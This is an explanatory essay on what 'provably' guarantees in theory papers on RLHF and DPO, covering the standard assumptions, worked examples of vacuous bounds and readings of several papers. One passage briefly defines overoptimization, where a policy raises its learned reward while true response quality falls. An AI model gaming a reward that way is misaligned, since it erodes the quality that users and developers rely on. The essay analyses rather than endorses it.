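# What the word "provably" delivers in the titles of AI alignment papers

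## What a provable guarantee says, and the assumptions behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training can give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers, so developers add a later stage in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The standard method for this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2023 theorists have published many papers on RLHF and related methods, and a good number of them have a title or abstract that calls a method "provably" efficient, robust or aligned, where "provably" refers to a theorem.

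A provable guarantee is a theorem that if certain assumptions hold, a learning method's error is at most a stated amount, with at least a stated probability. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. It makes three numbered assumptions, about how people choose, which reward functions the learner considers and how large a reward can be. If these hold, the paper's method comes within a stated distance of a target with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the reader can pick.

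The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it gives no reason to believe the assumptions. An engineer may calculate correctly that a bridge will carry forty tonnes if its steel has the rated strength. If the steel is weaker, the calculation is still correct, but nobody can learn from it whether the bridge will stand. Likewise, a learning method may or may not work well when its assumptions fail. Showing that it breaks down requires a different theorem, with its own assumptions, or an experiment.

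### RLHF in symbols

A policy $\pi$ is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product of token probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice.

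*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset for RLHF consists of $n$ such comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

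RLHF turns these records into a new policy in two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. From a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, training picks the one under which the recorded choices are most probable:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

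The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change its result, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward.

The developer then trains the policy to score well on $\hat r$ without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

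Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses like those in the data, and a policy that moves too far from the old one can produce responses whose scores are wrong.

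This problem has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference policy times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that "Zuma" and "Ramaphosa" are the only possible responses, that the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the formula multiplies Ramaphosa's 0.4 by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ and leaves Zuma's 0.6 alone. After division by the sum, the new policy names Ramaphosa with probability 0.83. With $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier would be about 22,000, and the policy would name him almost every time.

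For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They solved the formula for the reward,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and noticed that $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. In the example, the first term is 0.37 for Ramaphosa and −0.63 for Zuma, which restores the reward difference of 1. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts this expression into the fitting step and so trains the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model:

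$$\min_{\pi}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

### The quantity that the theorems bound

Most guarantees limit the suboptimality gap. Let $r^\star$ be the true reward, the hidden score that the theory supposes to lie behind people's choices, and let $J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[r^\star(x,y)]$ be the average true reward of a policy. The gap is

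$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the method produces and $\pi^\star$ is a comparison policy, often but not always the best one. The learned reward $\hat r$ does not appear. A policy can raise its learned reward while the true quality of its responses falls, a failure known as overoptimization, and a bound on the gap limits the damage in terms of true quality. Definitions vary a little. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, subtract the KL penalty inside $J$, so that their gap also charges the policy for departing from the reference.

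### Asymptotic, finite-sample and worst-case results

An asymptotic result describes what happens as the number of comparisons grows without limit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves one for the case where raters rank $K$ responses at once. A developer can fit the reward to the whole rankings or first split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT model. The paper shows that, in the limit, the estimate from whole rankings varies less than the estimate from pairs. The theorem does not give the size of either error for a developer with 50,000 rankings.

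A finite-sample bound does apply at a given $n$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove one for χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with a suitable choice of $\beta$,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

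The sign $\lesssim$ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward, $V_{\max}$ limits the reward differences the learned policies can express, $C^{\pi^\star}$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Each symbol stands for an assumption defined below.

Such a bound is an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller, so the method with the smaller bound is not necessarily the better one. Zhu and colleagues also give finite-sample bounds for the two ways of using rankings. These put the methods in the opposite order from the asymptotic theorem, because the bound for whole rankings has an extra factor that grows with $K$. They suspect that their analysis is loose there.

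A worst-case upper bound holds for every problem in a class, as the χPO bound does for every problem that meets its assumptions. A worst-case lower bound means that every method leaves at least a certain gap on some problem in the class. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, Zhu and colleagues show that this gap is at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ limits how poor the coverage may be. Their own method matches this bound up to a constant. They also construct a problem with four responses on which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it gets. This example disproves the claim that the policy always succeeds, but it doesn't show how often real chat data resemble the example.

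A bound can be true but vacuous, meaning that it would hold even for a method that ignores the data. Suppose the formula for χPO is given modest values, with $R_{\max}=1$, $V_{\max}=2$, a coverage coefficient of 10, a million candidate policies, $\delta=0.05$ and a hidden constant of 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 1.9, which is vacuous because rewards between 0 and 1 cannot produce a gap above 1. With the other inputs unchanged, the bound falls to 0.1 only at about 3.7 million comparisons.

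Some theorists use "vacuous" more narrowly, to mean that a bound is infinite. Song and colleagues call one of their bounds "never vacuous" because its constant is always finite, though they note elsewhere in the paper that the constant can be exponentially large. Someone deciding whether to rely on a method needs to know whether the bound is smaller than the worst possible error.

### The standard assumptions

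*The Bradley–Terry model.* This assumption ties people's choices to the true reward:

$$\mathbb P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^\star(x,y_1)-r^\star(x,y_2)\big),$$

or, in other words, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference in true reward. If the Ramaphosa answer is worth 2 points more than the Zuma answer, raters pick it 88% of the time. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a picture of a noisy rater, who sees each response's reward plus a random error and picks the larger total; the formula follows when the errors are independent and have one particular bell-like shape, the Gumbel distribution. The model has a strong consequence, which studies of human raters can test: log-odds add up along a chain. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Some theorems need less. Zhan and colleagues allow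 other increasing functions in place of $\sigma$, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, also treat preferences with no underlying reward at all.

*Realizability.* The learner searches a function class, a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions or a set $\Pi$ of policies, and the truth must be in it:

$$r^\star\in\mathcal R\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi^\star_\beta\in\Pi,$$

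where $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the policy that solves the penalized training problem under the true reward. For a chat model this means that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true score of every answer to every prompt, up to a shift for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues use a narrower class, the linear functions $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, in which $\phi$ is a fixed list of features, usually from the last layers of an existing model, and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. They point out that InstructGPT's developers could go on training $\phi$ as well, and that they hold it fixed for simplicity. When an assumed model such as Bradley–Terry or the function class does not contain the truth, statisticians speak of misspecification.

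*Bounded reward.* The true reward must stay within a known range, $0\le r^\star(x,y)\le R_{\max}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this also limits how often raters can agree. With $R_{\max}=5$, they must choose the wrong president at least 7 times in 1,000, however obvious the mistake. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the χPO bound, about 22,000 at $R_{\max}=5$, comes from this limit. When one response wins nearly every comparison, raising its reward further hardly changes the votes, so estimating the difference takes a great many votes. Huang and colleagues regard the factor's exponential growth with $R_{\max}$ as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Many theorems also need a limit on the learned reward, which developers can impose by clipping the scores.

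*Coverage.* The data must represent the responses that a policy would produce. A concentrability coefficient expresses this as a number. The version in the χPO bound is the average ratio of two probabilities,

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

when the responses in the data come from the reference policy. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same. For the policy in the earlier example, which moved Ramaphosa from 0.4 to 0.83, it is about 1.8. If the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of a million.

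The coefficient enters the proofs through one inequality. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy, then its average absolute error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon}$. A reward that is accurate on the data is therefore also accurate on the new policy's responses when coverage is good, but may not be when coverage is poor.

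Single-policy coverage requires a moderate $C^{\pi^\star}$ for the comparison policy alone. All-policy coverage requires a moderate $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^{\pi}$, so the data must represent every policy the learner might consider, including bad ones. Song and colleagues use the largest ratio instead of the average, and define a condition of intermediate strength that covers only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. Coverage does not always need a separate assumption. Wu and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty never changes a response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor appears in their bound for training on fresh comparisons, and at $\beta=0.1$ it is again about 22,000. Later measurements on language models give evidence about how large the coefficients are in practice.

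The bounds also depend on the *size of the function class*, because with more candidates, more of them will fit the data by luck. This dependence enters through $\log|\Pi|$ or $\log|\mathcal R|$. For a developer choosing a chat model from a million finished policies, the logarithm is $\log 10^6\approx 14$. For infinite classes, theorists replace the count with the number of small regions needed to cover the class. For linear rewards, the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features $d$. Size can also be measured by description length. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound for models trained on several related tasks that depends on how briefly the trained models can be encoded together, not on how many parameters they have.

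*Independent samples.* The records must be separate draws from one fixed source. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) has the condition in its usual form:

$$x_i\sim\rho\ \text{independently},\qquad y_i,\,y_i'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\ \text{independently},$$

after which a rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The errors of independent raters tend to cancel, which is why the bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Forty ratings from one user who asks the same chat model the same question forty times do not count as forty independent samples. The gap, moreover, is an average over the same $\rho$, so the guarantee concerns users who ask the kinds of questions that are in the data.

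*Exact optimization.* Each "max" or "min" in the formulas above is an instruction to find the best member of the class, and the theorems usually suppose that the method succeeds:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \widehat L(\pi),$$

where $\widehat L$ is the training objective. A chat model whose training stops after one pass through the comparisons satisfies this only if its weights are by then the best in the whole class. Zhan and colleagues say openly that the central step of their algorithm is computationally hard in general, and offer an approximate version for practical use. Song and colleagues take a different route and assume outright that the learned reward has a small average error on responses from the reference policy, without asking how training achieved it.

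### Three grades of checkability

Some assumptions are easier to check than others. An assumption is testable if a developer can verify it from data they already have. One example is the limit $V_{\max}$ in the χPO theorem, which Huang and colleagues note a developer can measure and enforce by clipping.

Evidence can provide only an estimate or a refutation of a partly testable assumption. One such assumption is that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some reward function. If large majorities of raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can produce those votes through the formula, so the assumption is false for those responses. Finding no such cycle does not confirm the assumption.

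An assumption is untestable if it refers to something that nobody observes, such as the true reward. The bound for χPO holds when $\beta$ has a suitable value. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know how to choose the ideal value from data, because it depends on the coverage and true reward of every policy. They offer a substitute that doesn't require knowing the coverage coefficient, but the bound then grows with $C^{\pi^\star}$ instead of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$.

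The grades describe what a check can establish, and an untestable assumption may well be true. The grades also depend on what the person checking has access to. A developer who has both the trained model and the reference policy can compute the ratio of their probabilities for any response, but a user who sees only the text of the answers can't.

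## What papers with "provably" in the title prove

### A dispute about the word

Some mathematicians object to "provably" even where nobody doubts the proof. In *Provably considered harmful*, a 2015 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Andrej Bauer complained that theoretical computer scientists misuse the term. Logicians call a statement provable when it has a proof in a specified formal system, so a "provably optimal algorithm" is one whose optimality has a proof. Since a paper that claims optimality ought to contain the proof anyway, Bauer thinks the title should just say "optimal algorithm". He contrasted this with an "unprovably optimal algorithm", which would be optimal although no proof of this exists. A logician could probably construct one, but nobody meets one in everyday life. He advised everyone except logicians to skip the word.

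A commenter named Thomas pointed out that Bauer sat on the programme committee of a conference that advertised "exact and provably correct algorithms". Bauer replied that he would ask for the word to be removed. Others defended it. Peter Selinger noted that much of computer science normally uses heuristic methods and accepts testing as evidence, so an author may want to signal that a method has a proof. Another reply gave the example of simulated annealing, a search method that provably converges towards the best solution. The convergence is a mathematical fact, but its practical effect is uncertain, and "provably" marks that difference. Thomas would accept the word in a title if the abstract explained what it means, for instance that the proof relies on certain assumptions.

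In his last comment, Bauer conceded that people who work on algorithms "have a real need for a word" for results they have proved, though he would rather label the unproved ones "heuristically optimal". His reason was that algorithms are mathematical objects, so demonstrating a property of one means proving it. This reasoning works for sorting algorithms but less well for alignment, because the quality of a chat model's answers also depends on raters, data and a large network, and a proof can only make assumptions about these.

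*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes machine learning papers more broadly for "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's term for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. One symptom is a theorem that lends authority to an experiment but doesn't support the paper's main claim. Lipton recalled that early in his PhD an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, since equations tend to persuade reviewers. Steinhardt admitted that a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in one of his own papers had little to do with the algorithm it proposed.

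Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. The paper that introduced Adam claimed to prove that it converges on convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and later work showed that the proof was wrong. Adam still performed well, and Lipton and Steinhardt add that a paper with faults of this kind is not necessarily a bad paper. The example suggests checking whether the theorem in an alignment paper concerns the method used in its experiments.

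### Five promises in thirteen titles

The examples here are thirteen papers on learning from human feedback, dated 2023 to 2026, with "provable" or "provably" in their titles. Six came from a list of papers already known to be relevant, and seven came from eighteen searches of a preprint archive, some of which were searches for known titles. The sample is neither random nor complete, so it can illustrate the kinds of guarantees the word refers to, but not how common each kind is.

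Five of the papers contain some version of the claim that a method needs little data. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, limit the number of questions a learner must put to a human teacher. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, fit a reward model using each comparison only once. Wu and colleagues analyse greedy sampling, in which the learner acts as if its current estimate were correct. Lee, Hong, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, ask whether such results need the KL penalty or also hold for other penalties. Zhan and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

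*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) and the paper behind Provably Robust DPO both promise tolerance of wrong labels. Provably Robust DPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for a known rate of mislabelling. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested this variant and several rivals on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, after flipping up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. The test gave the variant the true error rate, which was known because the labels had been flipped deliberately, but a developer with real raters has to estimate it.

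Two more titles promise less overoptimization. One is from a 2024 paper with a proof about adding a fine-tuning term to the training objective. The other, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), is the most ambitious of the thirteen.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) promise convergence. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) and *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) apply "provable" to alignment itself, the latter in its subtitle, which offers "provable and scalable offline alignment".

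The table lists the formal results of seven of these papers. $T$ is the number of comparisons or rounds, $d$ is the number of features, and regret is the sum of the suboptimality gaps over all rounds. $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. A dash means the question is left open.

| Paper | Formal result | Main assumptions | Is the algorithm analysed the one that was run? |
|---|---|---|---|
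| Kong and Yang | $O(H\dim_R^2)$ questions about rewards give a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best; $H$ is the length of the task, $\dim_R$ the complexity of the reward class | A person can state the reward of a given action, with random noise | — |
| Zhan and colleagues | The gap to a comparison policy is small if the data cover that policy | A known choice model, realizability, bounded reward | The central step is computationally hard in general; the paper offers an approximation |
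| Li, Qian and colleagues | Gap of $\tilde O(d\sqrt{\kappa/T})$ when the learner picks the comparisons | Bradley–Terry model; reward linear in fixed features | No: the experiments approximate the update |
| Wu and colleagues | Regret grows like $\log T$; with fixed data, about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons give a gap of $\varepsilon$ | Finite, realizable class; KL penalty; coverage for fixed data | Yes, in small simulations without a language model |
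| Lee and colleagues | Regret of order $d^4(\log T)^2$ or $d^2\sqrt T$, whichever is smaller, times other factors | Preferences follow a bilinear formula in $d$ features; feature coverage | — |
| *Sign-SZPO* | The policy converges | Preference rises with reward, by an unknown formula | — |
| Li, Ju and Shroff | The final policy converges: exactly if idealized, to a neighbourhood if parameterized | Safety limits that some policy meets with room to spare; bounded rewards; every response possible | No: the experiments use a different policy update |

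### One-pass reward modelling

Li, Qian and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ on fixed features. Theorists choose linear rewards largely because they can analyse them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which gives guarantees for models that train on their own judgments, also has a linear setting. It acknowledges that extending such results to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, is a major open problem.

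The usual way to learn $\theta$ from a stream of comparisons is to refit it to all past data after each new vote. The total work then grows like $T^2\log T$. The one-pass method makes a single adjustment per comparison and throws the comparison away:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \Big\{g_t^\top\theta+\frac{1}{2s}\,\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2_{H_t}\Big\},\qquad \|v\|_{H}=\sqrt{v^\top H v}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the slope of the fitting error on the newest comparison and $s$ is a step size. The matrix $H_t$ measures how much information the comparisons so far provide about each direction of $\theta$. The update moves $\theta$ freely in directions with little information and only slightly in directions with a lot. Total work grows in proportion to $T$, but memory use does not grow with $T$.

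In the active version, the learner also chooses which prompt and pair of responses to ask about. It picks those with the largest $\|z\|_{H_t^{-1}}$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. This norm measures how uncertain their reward difference still is. The theorem then bounds the gap by $\tilde O(d\sqrt{\kappa/T})$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof begins with a bound of roughly $\sqrt d$ on the error in $\theta_t$, measured by $H_t$, which holds with high probability. For any prompt, the reward lost by choosing the final policy's response over the best one is at most the average, over all rounds, of this error times the uncertainty about that pair of responses. In every round, the learner asked about a pair at least as uncertain. A standard lemma limits the sum of the uncertainties of the chosen pairs to about $\sqrt{\kappa dT}$, because each answer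 reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. Multiplying by $\sqrt d$ and dividing by $T$ gives the bound $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ on the lost reward.

This bound has no concentrability coefficient because the learner can query the comparisons where its estimates are most uncertain. The theorem assumes it can choose any prompt and any pair of possible responses, but in the experiments it chose from an existing dataset with two responses per prompt.

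The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/[\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))]$ over all possible reward differences $u$. The expression is 4 when raters split evenly and about 150 when the difference is 5, because a lopsided vote carries little information. Li, Qian and colleagues measured $\kappa$ at about 172 during training on features from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which corresponds to a largest reward difference of about 5. With their 4,096 features and 6,400 comparisons, $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ comes to about 670, which is vacuous as a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed about 5. The bound would fall to 1 after some 2.9 billion comparisons, before counting the constants and logarithms. If the features vary along only a few directions, a finer analysis than the stated theorem's might give a much smaller number.

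"Efficient" also refers to two different improvements here. In the active setting, the new method uses less computing time and memory than an earlier method that refits the model each time, but has the same statistical bound. With a fixed dataset, the new bound is smaller than the one by Zhu and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, about 13 at the measured value.

The experiments best support the claim about computing time. The new method took 1,489 seconds, while the earlier active method took 4,982. After 6,400 selected comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts, the new method predicted the preferred response 70.4% of the time, and the earlier active method 69.8%. With comparisons chosen at random, conventional fitting reached 69.5%, and the one-pass update scored about one and a half percentage points below the new method. To avoid storing a matrix of almost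 17 million entries, the experiments approximated the update with three steps of an iterative solver and omitted a projection that the theorem requires. The new method's advantage shrank in a further test that used a fixed dataset and combined both fitting methods with Adam.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a later paper, reports that actively selecting comparisons has little or no benefit over random sampling in online DPO, which trains a model on comparisons of its own fresh responses. Its proposed explanation is that modern models start with strong knowledge from pretraining and already produce varied candidates, so a random choice is good enough. The study tested only one selection strategy, different from the one above, and no models with 70 billion parameters or more. Its result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that active selection does well in the worst case,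 because random selection can do badly in that case and still be adequate on ordinary prompts.

### Greedy sampling

Many earlier methods with guarantees alter the learner's estimates. Some add a bonus for uncertain responses so that the learner explores them, which theorists call optimism. Others subtract a penalty, which they call pessimism. Both can take a lot of computation. The title result of Wu and colleagues is that under a KL penalty the learner can use its estimates unaltered. This works because every candidate for the best policy stays within the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ mentioned earlier, so the learner gets some information about all of them from responses drawn from the reference policy.

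Their main theorems cover general preferences, where each pair of responses has some probability that raters prefer the first, and cycles are allowed. Without a reward, "best" needs another definition. The paper uses a game in which two policies compete for the raters' votes and each pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The target is the equilibrium of this game, and a policy's gap is its shortfall from the equilibrium value when it meets its strongest opponent. In each round the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, records the vote, refits the preference probabilities and computes the new equilibrium. The regret satisfies

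$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(e^{1/\beta}\,D\,\log(NT/\delta)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate preference functions and $D$ measures how often new comparisons can surprise a learner that has fitted the old ones. The best earlier result for general preferences implied growth like $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14.

With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons that guarantees a gap of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The constant depends heavily on the KL penalty $\beta$. It is about 95,000 for $\beta=1$ and about $2\times10^{39}$ for $\beta=0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding constants are 120 and about 80 billion. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption extends the theorem to more kinds of raters, but the guarantee then requires far more data.

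This theorem also multiplies the constant by a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the reference policy to its frequency in the dataset. By this definition, the coefficient is infinite if even one possible response is missing from the dataset, and no dataset contains every possible response to a prompt. If the frequencies are replaced with probabilities under the policy that wrote the responses, the coefficient can be as low as 1. A developer would need to know that the proof still holds after this substitution.

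The simulations used six possible responses, five-dimensional features and $\beta=1$. Greedy sampling and optimism accumulated regret at similar rates, though greedy sampling did slightly worse in later rounds, as expected from its larger constant. The simulations confirm the theorem's prediction in a setting that meets its assumptions, but they don't test whether a language model meets those assumptions.

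Lee and colleagues show that regret can also grow slowly, at a nearly logarithmic rate, with penalties other than KL. Their bound is the smaller of two expressions, and when either is useful depends on the number of features, $d$. With 4,096 features, and leaving the other factors aside, the average regret per round under the $d^2\sqrt T$ expression drops below 1 only after $d^4$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, rounds. The bound is informative for problems with a handful of features, and its theoretical contribution is to show that fast learning does not depend on KL in particular.

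### Convergence under safety limits

A convergence theorem concerns the optimization itself, which can need little information. *Sign-SZPO*, for example, assumes only that people are more likely to prefer a response with a higher reward, and does not require the formula that links reward to preference. The algorithm estimates which of two policies is better, ignoring by how much, and uses the answer to set the direction of the next change.

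Li, Ju and Shroff treat a harder problem, in which a model has to be helpful and also satisfy one or more safety limits. Separate reward models score the different qualities. For one helpfulness reward $R_h$ and one safety reward $R_s$, the task is to make the average $R_h$ high while the average $R_s$ stays at or above zero. The standard approach turns this into a search for a balance point:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R_h(x,y)+\lambda R_s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

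The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. Training raises it while the average safety score is below zero and lowers it while the score is above zero. Changing the multiplier changes the policy's objective, and the resulting change in the policy shifts the multiplier's target, so the two can keep oscillating.

A simpler problem shows the effect. One player chooses $u$ to raise the product $uv$ while the other chooses $v$ to lower it. The balance point is $u=v=0$. If both take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from that point by $\sqrt{1.01}$. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. Standard methods for the safety problem generally guarantee results only for the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer deploys the last one, which is why the title includes the phrase "last-iterate".

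The proposed remedy, called optimism although it has nothing to do with bonuses for uncertainty, first takes a provisional step and then uses the predicted policy and multiplier to correct the real one. For idealized policies, whose probabilities can be set freely for every response, the theorem is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^\star-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\ \le\ A\,q^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<q<1,$$

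where $A$ is a constant, $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\lambda_t$ are the policy and multiplier after $t$ steps, and the stars mark the solution. If $q$ were 0.99, the bound would halve about every 69 steps. The distance shrinks to zero, so the last policy converges exactly.

One assumption is that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least some $p_{\min}>0$. This is true of a language model that assigns every token a positive probability and writes answers of limited length. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers 100 tokens long, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses, so $p_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-450}$, which is too small to be of much use in a bound that depends on it.

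A real model is parameterized: training adjusts the weights of a network and can change the probabilities only indirectly and approximately. For this case Li, Ju and Shroff add assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities respond to the weights and how large the error of each step is. The bound acquires an extra term,

$$\frac{2(1-q^{t})}{1-q}\ \mathrm{gap}(\varepsilon_{\text{approx}},p_{\min}),$$

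which does not vanish as training goes on. With $q=0.99$ it approaches 200 times the residual error written as "gap", whose size depends on the errors in the updates and on $p_{\min}$. The policy ends up somewhere in a neighbourhood of the solution, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it keeps circling there. The abstract states this restriction openly, though the title leaves it out.

The experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model departs further from the theory. The analysed method adjusts the weights by a natural policy gradient, which takes account of how each weight affects the model's probabilities. The experiment instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF method that clips large changes in probability, and applied the correction only to the multiplier. It also used large step sizes, chosen to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the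 safety limit and kept its helpfulness score competitive, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. This is evidence that the correction helps when training is unstable. A developer who could reduce the step size would also want a comparison with a well-tuned standard method.

### The comparison policy and the meaning of "aligned"

The meaning of a small suboptimality gap depends on the policy used for comparison. Li, Qian and colleagues use a policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward, while Wu and colleagues use the best policy after the KL penalty, which may still be poor in absolute terms. In the earlier example about the president of South Africa, with $\beta=1$ as in the greedy-sampling simulations, the optimal penalized policy correctly names Ramaphosa 64% of the time. A method with a zero gap from this policy would therefore give the wrong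 name 36% of the time.

The abstracts vary in how well they meet Thomas's condition that they explain "provably". Li, Qian and colleagues mention both the Bradley–Terry model and the linear reward. Lee and colleagues state their coverage assumption and give the full bounds, including the powers of $d$. Wu and colleagues mention neither realizability nor the exponential constant in their abstract, although they acknowledge in the paper that greedy sampling introduces an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Kong and Yang give the number of questions to the teacher, which is only part of what learning requires, because the method explores its environment before asking any.

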